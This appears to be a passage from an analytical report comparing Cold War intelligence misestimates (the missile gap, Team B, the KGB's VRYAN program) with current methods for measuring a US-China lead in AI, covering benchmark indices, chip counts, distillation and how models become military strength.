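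In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts concluded that the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. This contradicted the current intelligence estimate, and the group's chairman briefed Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* includes a statement from the time in which officials conceded that they did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. Newspapers and politicians were less cautious. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not reveal the secret U-2 flights to refute it.

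Officials briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was uninformed until he took office. The briefing might still have left him in doubt, since the agencies disagreed with each other.

Photographs from the first spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, settled the question over the following year. In 1961 the agencies first lowered their estimate for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100 launchers, though individual agencies' figures ranged from "a few" to 125. A later 1961 document, also published by the Office of the Historian, said that 50 to 100 was probably too high. In September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the Office of the Historian's edition of the September estimate, attributes this "sharp downward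 revision" to new information. Day gives the real number as four.

The same information strongly supported the agencies' estimate of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. The Soviet Union was deploying those missiles in some numbers, but not the intercontinental missiles that the missile gap was about. Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better weapon than the R-7, which took up to 20 hours to prepare and needed large launch sites that bombers could find.

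The United States continued its missile buildup after correcting the estimate. It had 57 operational ICBMs in 1961 and went on to deploy about 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes a recording in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that the gap was a myth that had done great harm. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told an audience that satellites had shown the earlier guesses to be far off and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

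In 1968 the CIA said that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. This account suits the CIA's interests, but it is partly fair, since Alsop's figure of 1,500 missiles was well above the official forecasts.

### The build-up that forecasters missed

By the end of 1961 there was a real missile gap in America's favour. In March 1963 the agencies wrote in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union was unwilling to accept strategic inferiority. But they saw no evidence that it was trying to match the United States in the number of intercontinental weapons, and they expected it to look for other ways to offset the American lead, perhaps missile defences. McNamara said publicly in 1965 that the Soviet leaders had given up the race for numbers.

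This forecast was wrong. By 1 October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, against 1,054 in the United States. The Soviet total included 120 launchers that may have been meant for targets in Europe, but it was larger than the American total even without them. The Soviet Union also had 516 launchers for missiles on submarines.

The analysts had reported the growth they could see. A later estimate, in the Office of the Historian's text, gave 205 to 235 operational ICBM launchers for mid-1964 and 250 to 350 for mid-1965, a steep rise from the handful of 1961. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) noted a pause in deployment, but also the first construction of hardened silos for single missiles, probably meant for new types. This was the start of the programme that would overtake the American one. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of the estimates, attributes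 the miss to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than those for several years ahead, which is consistent with Marshall's warning in 1966 that analysts could forecast forces only four or five years ahead.

The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued from this record that the United States had expected a missile gap for about three years and had spent much longer underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. He was responding to the many people who had concluded from the missile gap that the United States always overestimated its rival and then overbuilt, so that each side's fear fed the other's. (The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier put such a spiral into equations.) Wohlstetter added that American spending on strategic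 forces had fallen steeply since the late 1950s, which is hard to explain if fear was driving it up.

He was largely right about the numbers for the 1960s, as the CIA's own history confirms. But American underestimates of the Soviet build-up in that decade don't show that the earlier American build-up was harmless. Soviet leaders may have built so many missiles partly because the United States had deployed so many after fearing a missile gap that never existed.

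Low forecasts can serve an interest too. McNamara was resisting Air Force requests for a much larger Minuteman force, and forecasts that the Soviet Union had stopped racing made those requests easier to resist. But he may simply have believed the forecasts, as the admirals of 1909 believed theirs.

### Team B

Wohlstetter's article encouraged critics of the CIA to demand a second opinion. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, had asked for one in 1975, but the CIA's director refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved one in May 1976. Sixteen outside experts formed three teams to examine the secret evidence. The team on Soviet strategy and objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

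Team B concluded that the agencies had repeatedly underrated Soviet military power and aims. In its view, Soviet leaders were planning to fight and win a nuclear war, and American analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviets thought about deterrence as Americans did. It also forecast that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the US arms control agency from 1977, later examined Team B's specific claims about weapons and called all of them wrong.

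Team B's claims about Soviet spending were better supported. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy, mainly because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make. Higher costs for the same weapons do not make an army stronger, though, and they can be a sign of a less efficient economy, which would be a reason to worry less about the long run.

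Pipes maintained in 2003 that the evidence had proved Team B right about Soviet nuclear strategy. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, more usefully distinguishes how the Soviet Union planned to fight a war from whether it wanted one. Soviet war plans were offensive, which hardly anyone disputed, but many signs suggested that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war at almost any cost. Team B treated evidence about the plans as evidence about Soviet intentions.

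Team B was likely to reach an alarming answer because its members were chosen from people who already thought the United States was underestimating the Soviet Union. Its findings leaked after the 1976 presidential election and helped shape the case for the military build-up that began late in Jimmy Carter's presidency and accelerated under Ronald Reagan.

### The KGB's computer model

Soviet analysts worried about the opposite danger. In the mid-1970s the KGB developed a computer program to measure the correlation of forces, the broad Soviet gauge of relative power. The fullest public account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report to the White House that the US government released in part in 2015.

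The program, called VRYAN after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, began operating in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of data. Military and economic specialists had reportedly chosen factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a tool. The Politburo received results monthly.

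VRYAN gave the combined military, economic and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts read the result as follows:

- **70:** a desirable margin of safety
- **60:** enough to be safe from an American first strike
- **45:** the Soviet score in 1984
- **40:** the danger threshold

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also reports a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of crossing that threshold. The evidence for this claim is weak. The Board found no link between the program and any military plan, and no sign that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on the score. It could not tell whether or how much the program influenced the Politburo.

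With these thresholds, the KGB turned an estimate of relative power into a prediction about American intentions. Its analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, so a falling score was a warning of attack, even if nobody in Washington had said or done anything new. An American observer could add up much the same kinds of resources and reach a different conclusion. The CINC index, which gives heavy weight to steel, energy and soldiers, put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the early 1980s.

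The score also affected what Soviet spies looked for. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. Advisers had reportedly persuaded him that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science. He made watching for signs of an attack the KGB's first priority. By 1983 its stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing. Some officers in London thought Moscow was mistaken, but the station sent alarming reports because headquarters wanted them. Those reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears.

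The Soviets had real grounds for fear. A surprise attack could have destroyed most of their bombers and submarines before they left their bases. The Board's own reconstruction suggests that the surviving forces could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet plans required. NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany late in 1983, and the Soviets calculated that Moscow would have about eight minutes' warning of an attack. But Soviet analysts made their own error about capability. Warsaw Pact sources gave the Pershing a range of 2,500 kilometres, when its actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

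In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers running the exercise did nothing. The Board called this correct, although the officers had acted on instinct, without guidance about what the Soviet moves might mean.

American analysts dismissed Soviet fear as propaganda, writing in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict with the United States. Benjamin Fischer's CIA article *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* explains that much of the evidence was fragmentary and came through British intelligence, which was protecting the identity of its KGB source. One paragraph, released in 2020, describes a 1981 KGB estimate that departed sharply from those of the 1970s.

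The Board concluded that the fear had been genuine. The National Security Archive (2015), the research group that fought for 12 years to get the report released, agrees, though some historians still think the danger was exaggerated. Much of what the Board knew about VRYAN came from human sources whom outsiders cannot question. The changes in Soviet readiness are stronger evidence. Over several years, Soviet commanders cut the launch time of submarines on duty from four hours to 20 minutes. This was expensive and hard to sustain, and would hardly have been necessary if the fear had been only propaganda.

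The same advisory board that had pressed for a rival team in the 1970s now said it did not want more "competitive analyses". It asked analysts to set out each plausible explanation and give it two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that propaganda was the most likely explanation. But if Soviet leaders did fear an attack, acting as though they didn't could have helped start a nuclear war.

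### Capacity, production and the later count

The table compares the main forecasts with what happened.

| What analysts forecast | Source and date | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 | Admiralty, 1909 | 17, possibly 21 | 10 |
| First Soviet atomic test | CIA, July 1949 | most likely mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet heavy bombers, 1960 | US estimates, 1956 | about 800 | under 200 |
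| Soviet ICBMs, 1961–62 | US estimate, August 1958 | perhaps 500 | 4 in 1961 |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | US estimate, early 1960 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | US estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 |
| Soviet numbers against American | US estimate, March 1963 | no sign of trying to match | 1,527 ICBM launchers against 1,054 in 1972 |
| Soviet Backfire bombers, early 1984 | Team B, 1976 | perhaps 500 | 235 |
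| Soviet power, with the US at 100 | KGB program, 1984 | 45 | nothing to count |

In the naval scare and the bomber and missile gaps, analysts mistook the capacity to produce for actual production. The German yards had room for more ships, and Soviet factories could probably have made more bombers and missiles. Neither government placed the orders that the forecasts assumed, and waits for armour plate also delayed German ships. The agencies' wording in August 1958 was accurate if it meant only that Soviet industry could build 500 missiles, but readers who wanted a forecast took it as one.

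The habit continued after the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts how the 1999 American estimate of missile threats separated what states "could" do from what they were "most likely" to do, but gave more prominence to the worst case. The agencies wrote that Iran "could" test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade, but it had not done so by the end of 2010.

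The forecasts for the 1960s went wrong in the opposite way. Analysts saw modest production and a pause, and took the current rate as a guide to what Soviet leaders would eventually want. A planner who had learned from the missile gap to ignore capacity and trust only visible deployment would have made the same mistake.

Most of these errors came to light because the weapons were large and stayed where people could count them. A battleship sat on a slipway for many months and then went to sea under her own name, and an R-7 needed a launch site that a satellite could photograph. But the count usually came after governments had committed the money. Britain, for example, had laid down its eight ships long before the spring of 1912. No photograph could confirm or refute VRYAN's figure of 45. Outsiders can sometimes count the chips and data centres that an AI model needs, much as they could count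 missile launch sites. But the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks, and a satellite cannot show how good it is or which armed forces are using it.

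## How a lead in AI is measured

Governments estimate a rival's position in AI from test scores, counts of chips and power stations, the careers of researchers, and spying. Officials and journalists tend to summarize this evidence as the number of months by which one country leads another. That number depends heavily on which models the analyst compares and how fast the whole field is moving.

### Test scores

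Published benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to obtain. Developers announce them with almost every new model, and outside groups such as the research organisation Epoch AI collect and compare them. The scores do not cover unreleased models, and leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI can only rate models with enough public results. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real American lead is longer than it appears from published scores.

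Public benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability, because developers know the tasks and can tune for them. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers push harder for good public scores. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this bias probably makes China look closer than it is.

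A government can avoid some of these problems by running its own tests. It can write new tasks, keep them secret and decide how much compute to give each model. But the results have been slow to come out. In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026. The department had released them weeks or months after the models came out and after its own technical work was finished. If a rival is four months behind, a two-month delay uses up half the lead. Remler wants assessments within 72 hours. The department published its test of Kimi K3 in the same month the model came out, so it can evidently move faster than it used to.

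Testers also need to know which model is answering them. Remler notes that someone who uses a Chinese model over the internet cannot technically confirm that it is the one advertised. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of routing some of their users' requests to its Claude models. If the accusation is true, a tester who sent questions through those services may have scored an American model and recorded the result as Chinese. Testers can rule this out only if a model's parameters are published, because they can then run it on their own computers, as CAISI did when it measured political bias in Chinese models.

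### Chips, power and people

Chip counts show how much training a country could do and how many copies of a model it could run. Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that without exports of advanced chips to China the United States would have more than ten times China's compute.

Compute is a poor guide to how good any one model is, though. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 120 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Yet the two models are less than three points apart on Epoch's combined scale of ability, and the American frontier has recently advanced by that much in about two months. Epoch labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken far more compute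 to train.

Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, according to an article for West Point's Modern War Institute by Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain and research scientist. At that rate, a developer would need about a ninth as much compute for the same result after two years. An analyst who counted chips would miss this improvement, much of which spreads through published papers.

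Chips matter more for how widely a country can use a model. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, has said it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference", meaning to run models for its customers. An army that wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once needs enough chips to do so, however cleverly the model was trained.

Buildings and power stations are easy to find but hard to interpret. Dotterrer reports that the United States has over four thousand data centres and China roughly four hundred, but this count treats a small server hall and a giant AI site alike. China has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times faster. This suggests that power is less likely to limit AI growth in China than in America. The figures do not show how much of China's electricity goes to AI, and an analyst who assumed that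 most of it did would mistake capacity for production, as the Admiralty did in 1909.

Policy can also change chip counts. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Eighteen of the world's twenty largest chip clusters still mainly used chips of that generation.

Figures on AI talent come out late. According to a tracker cited by Dotterrer, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. The 2022 figures are now four years old. A better clue may be the backgrounds of the roughly two hundred researchers credited with DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Nearly all had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Such counts depend on researchers publishing under their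 own names, which they may stop doing if they join a secret project.

### Spying and distillation

Spies can in principle learn about things the other evidence doesn't cover, such as an unreleased model or what a company has told its government. But their reports are hard to check, and an engineer who knows how good a model is may not know who in the armed forces is using it.

Spying on a rival's AI program can change the balance as well as measure it. If an agency steals a model's parameters, its country gains the model's full capabilities without adding chips or researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. The victim may not know about the theft and may still believe it has a lead.

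A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself, by training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models in "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Beijing called such accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested. The American agencies and companies making the allegations have an interest in tighter controls, but they are also the ones able to see the traffic to the models.

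CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes unauthorised distillation as a way for Chinese developers to get around their shortage of compute. Distillation makes a lead harder to interpret because a distilled model's score partly reflects the work of the company it copied. Suppose a Chinese developer working alone would be twelve months behind, but gets to within four months by training on the outputs of American models. Four months is the right figure for a planner worried about a war this year, because a cyberattack does the same damage wherever the attacker's model learned its skills. Twelve months may be closer to the right figure for a planner deciding whether to cut off access to American models. Distillation also needs a better model to copy, so it probably helps a follower stay close more than it helps it overtake.

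Chip counts can mislead. An analyst who sees a strong model trained on few chips may credit the developer with a new algorithm, when the rest of the computing behind the model was done in California.

### Turning a score into months

A lead in months is the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. Most published estimates rely on an overall score, and the most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.

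Epoch AI calculates the gap between the United States and China as follows:

1. Pick a day, and find the Chinese model with the highest score up to then.
2. Look back through the record of the best American scores.
3. Find the last day on which the best American model was no better than that Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal.
4. Count the time between the two days.
5. Repeat for every day in the period and take the average.

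Kimi K3 makes a good worked example. These are the relevant scores from a later table by Epoch AI:

| Model | Country | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | United States | 5 February | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | 5 March | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 23 April | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 9 June | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July | 157.3 |

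GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, just outside the one-point tolerance. American models therefore passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, 133 days before Kimi K3 was released, a lead of 4.4 months.

The result is less precise than it looks. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro. The lead would then have been measured from GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, making it 2.8 months. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, so a quarter of a point is well within the uncertainty. The low end of that range gives a lead of 5.3 months and the high end gives 2.8. Those figures assume the American scores are exact, but Epoch refits the index as new results come in, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score has moved by nearly a point between editions.

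There is also a short cut:

lead in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per year × 12

Claude Fable 5 was about 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, that lead again equals a little over four months of progress.

A lead measured in months depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap in scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The rate since then has been about 15 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 8. A 5-point gap equals 4 months at the newer rate and 7.5 months at the older one. If both sides speed up this much and the gap stays at 5 points, the lead falls from 7.5 months to 4. A minister who hears only the figures in months may think the rival has been catching up.

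The leader can also pull further ahead in ability while its lead in months stays the same, which is just as easy to misread. A steady seven-month lead would have meant a gap of under 5 points at the old rate, but means nearly 9 points at the new one.

Measuring the gap in months also does not show how far ahead the leader has jumped. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April widened the gap with Kimi K2.6, then the best Chinese model on the index, from 7.6 to 10.7 points. The gap in months stayed at just over five, because it is counted from November 2025, when American models passed Kimi K2.6's level. A government therefore cannot use the months figure on the day of a release to judge whether the new model has altered the balance.

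### Why current estimates differ

| Who | What they compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best American and best Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | best closed and best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | about 8 months |
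| CAISI and AISI | hacking by Kimi K3 and the best comparison models | July 2026 | 0 tasks against 20, out of 41 |
| Stanford's AI Index | best American and best Chinese models | 2026 edition | 2.7% |

The four-month figure in the second row compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. It is the easiest figure to misread because this comparison overlaps with the one between countries. Most leading Chinese models are open, and the most advanced American models are closed. But OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its stronger models closed.

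Epoch AI also used a more generous rule for open models than it had for Chinese ones. It refitted its index many times on random resamples of the data, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The open model only had to be close enough that the difference might be chance. For the same models over the same five months, this rule gives a lag of four months, requiring a higher score gives six, and dividing the 8-point gap by 14 points a year gives almost seven.

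CAISI's eight-month estimate refers to one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Epoch's index, that model was 6.5 months behind at release if scores within a point count as equal, and 8.5 months behind if they do not. CAISI used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the two organisations agree, but the choice of tolerance alone could explain the difference between their estimates. Two Chinese models released earlier the same month, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on Epoch's index, so it would be risky to judge China's position from DeepSeek alone.

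The July test by CAISI and AISI measured only hacking and found a much starker gap than the four or five months by which Kimi K3 trailed in general ability. To express the hacking gap in months, an analyst would need to know when American models last scored zero on the same tasks.

A single benchmark can mislead by showing a lead that a broader index does not. Remler reports that GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026, scored 56.2% on a test of software engineering through a computer's command line, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two months older, scored 54%. But GLM-5 is 7 points below GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index, a gap of about half a year of progress. The specific skill usually matters more than the average for a military question, but a government has to choose the skill before it sees the scores. Otherwise, it could choose a skill because the scores show the lead it was looking for.

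Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the Stanford figure of 2.7%. Such a percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale starts. Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 is 3% of its score on Epoch's index. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the lead would become 8%, even though the models' abilities would not have changed.

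Rankings are an even cruder measure. On the list kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, although its performance had not declined. Several American companies had released new models, and each one pushed it down a place, even when the models came from the same country.

Officials usually claim a lead without giving a unit of measurement. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". Lutnick had drawn the same conclusion from the Kimi K3 test in July. Both claims agree with every estimate in the table, but neither man specified in what skill America leads or by how much, so no later evidence could show that they had exaggerated. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening, an unusual admission for a Chinese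 developer, but he gave no figure either.

### When the tests fail

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing countries when the best models solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. A Chinese model that reaches the same score next year will appear equal to the best American models on this test, however much they have improved by then.

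Some tests are also faulty. FrontierMath's makers corrected the set after finding errors affecting 42% of its problems. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole test, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a very high score may partly reflect memory.

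Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory.

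Testing models in a standard harness is the fairer way to rank them. But a government that wants to know what a rival's armed forces could do with a model should care more about the higher score it gets in a better harness, because those forces would build the best harness they could. A testing body may badly underrate a Chinese model if it uses a basic harness. A developer that tests its own model in a polished harness will make it look further ahead of rivals than it is.

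The time horizon used by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, looks better suited to judging leads. It is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. But METR has few very long tasks to test models on, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" by spring 2026.

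If tests give only a lower bound on the leading model's time horizon, they give only a lower bound on its lead. Suppose a Chinese model has a horizon of 8 hours, and that horizons double every four months, which is close to recent estimates. The lead is one doubling, or four months, if the best American model's true horizon is 16 hours, but three doublings, or a year, if it is 64 hours. METR's current tasks cannot distinguish between these two cases, and the uncertainty is greatest for the models that governments most want to compare.

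### What a model can do, regardless of the gap

Remler thinks governments should worry less about leads. In his view, talk of a race makes American policymakers complacent when the gap widens and defeatist when it narrows. He would instead ask what a Chinese model can do, and whether it has become capable enough to endanger the United States. For example, a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it.

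Remler illustrates this with two charts of scores on CyBench, a set of professional hacking exercises. The first tracks the best American and best Chinese scores over time and shows the United States pulling away. The second uses the same kind of scores but adds rough thresholds for basic exploitation, multistep attacks, and complex operations that a model carries out alone. It shows Chinese models moving up towards the more dangerous levels. Remler judged that the Chinese models tested so far could handle common security tasks but needed a person's help with complicated attacks. He expected Chinese models to manage without that help sometime in 2026. Kimi K3 made one complete run through a simulated network in July, which gives his forecast some support.

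The scores behind the charts are inconsistent and incomplete. Several of the American scores came from companies that tested their own models on subsets of 35 to 40 tasks, using their own harnesses (the software around a model). Other scores came from independent testers using a standard harness. Remler acknowledges that models with better harnesses score higher on identical tasks, so differences in harnesses may account for some of the widening gap in the first chart. He had no scores to plot for several of the newest Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.

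Absolute measures have two advantages. They don't change when the pace of progress does, and they cover dangers that have little to do with the balance between states. For example, a criminal gang can do harm with a downloaded open-weight model even if the model is months behind the frontier. Safeguards matter as much as capability for this kind of danger, and Remler reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as two American models.

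But an absolute measure covers only one side of a military balance. Suppose a Chinese model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw. This matters a great deal if American networks are full of such flaws, but much less if an American model found them six months earlier and engineers have fixed them. The lead in months measures how much time defenders had to fix them. Absolute ability also almost never falls, so an analyst who watches only that will report a growing threat every year, regardless of who the rival is or what it intends. Remler himself uses American models as reference points throughout, partly because independent tests of Chinese ones are scarce.

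A government needs both kinds of measure. It can decide whether to patch hospital computers this month by looking at what available models can do, but it needs to consider what both sides can do to judge whether the odds in a war have changed.

### AI models compared with battleships and missiles

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and expect different governments to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Two sides could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. The Admiralty misjudged how many battleships Germany would have in 1912, but everyone agreed on what a battleship was and that more of them were better. By contrast, the number of AI models a country has means little, since one very good model may be worth more than fifty ordinary ones. The closest equivalent to fleet size is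 the number of copies of a model that a country's chips can run at once, and estimating that requires knowing about both the chips and the model.

A battleship also belonged to one navy, while frontier models belong to companies that sell access to customers in many countries. Dotterrer expects many of the American military's own AI tools to run in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An American officer can even download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, whereas the German navy had to build its own dreadnoughts.

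Some AI capabilities are easier to observe than earlier military technology was, but others are hidden. AI companies publish test scores and sell their products to the public, while navies did neither with their ships. An analyst in Beijing can learn more about GPT-6 Astra in an afternoon than the CIA learned about the R-7 missile in a year. Unreleased models are harder to assess, because a company can replace a model inside its own data centre without changing anything visible from outside.

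The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is probably how quickly AI can be copied. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because governments can deny others enriched uranium and precision equipment. When someone leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, programmers around the world produced improved versions within weeks. Dotterrer argues that chips cannot be withheld as uranium can, because they are ordinary commercial goods that many countries buy. Remler is more hopeful about export controls and says they have limited what Chinese companies can train and run. The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can use more than they have kept its developers from following closely behind the American frontier.

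An estimate of the AI balance may be out of date before officials clear it for publication, whereas a careful estimate of the naval balance stayed useful for some time because German yards took three years or more to build a large warship. Dotterrer concludes that the advantage will go to whichever armed forces can put a widely available model to work first.

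## How AI capability becomes military strength

Conversion means the steps that turn a technical capability into usable military strength. An army that wants to use a frontier model has to obtain it, run it on secure computers, give it data, connect it to weapons and command systems, retrain its people, and do all this across a large force. These steps can overlap, but each has its own causes of delay, and a country that is quick at one may be slow at another.

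### From a model to a fighting force

Few armed forces could build a frontier model, so they depend on companies, which can refuse. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States would first have to pass a law. But the Pentagon has found other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Armed forces that can make do with an open-weight model don't need a supplier's permission.

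Secure access is harder in the field than at headquarters because the enemy can cut a unit's connection to a distant data centre. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or sensors. Armies willing to run a smaller open-weight model on computers they carry could bring AI into use in the field sooner, though they would give up some of the frontier model's ability.

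The model then needs data, which armed forces keep in many separate systems with different formats and access rules. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, a chapter by a US government commission on AI, called for existing Pentagon programmes to work with one shared system by 2025 where possible. In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI tool took less than a minute to produce plans that scored 97% for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. But War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that the vendor had already cleaned the spreadsheets and put the data into a consistent form. If that preparation took one person eight hours, the tool would have to solve about 27 problems with the same data before it saved any working time. Countries with recent combat experience probably have an advantage in data. Ukraine and Russia have years of it from drone warfare,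 whereas China has not fought a major war since 1979.

Connecting a model to weapons and command systems involves many people who want different things. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), imagines that AI has worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody still has to set up factories and production processes and take "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and the armed forces then face thousands more before they can use the swarms. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects and missed it.

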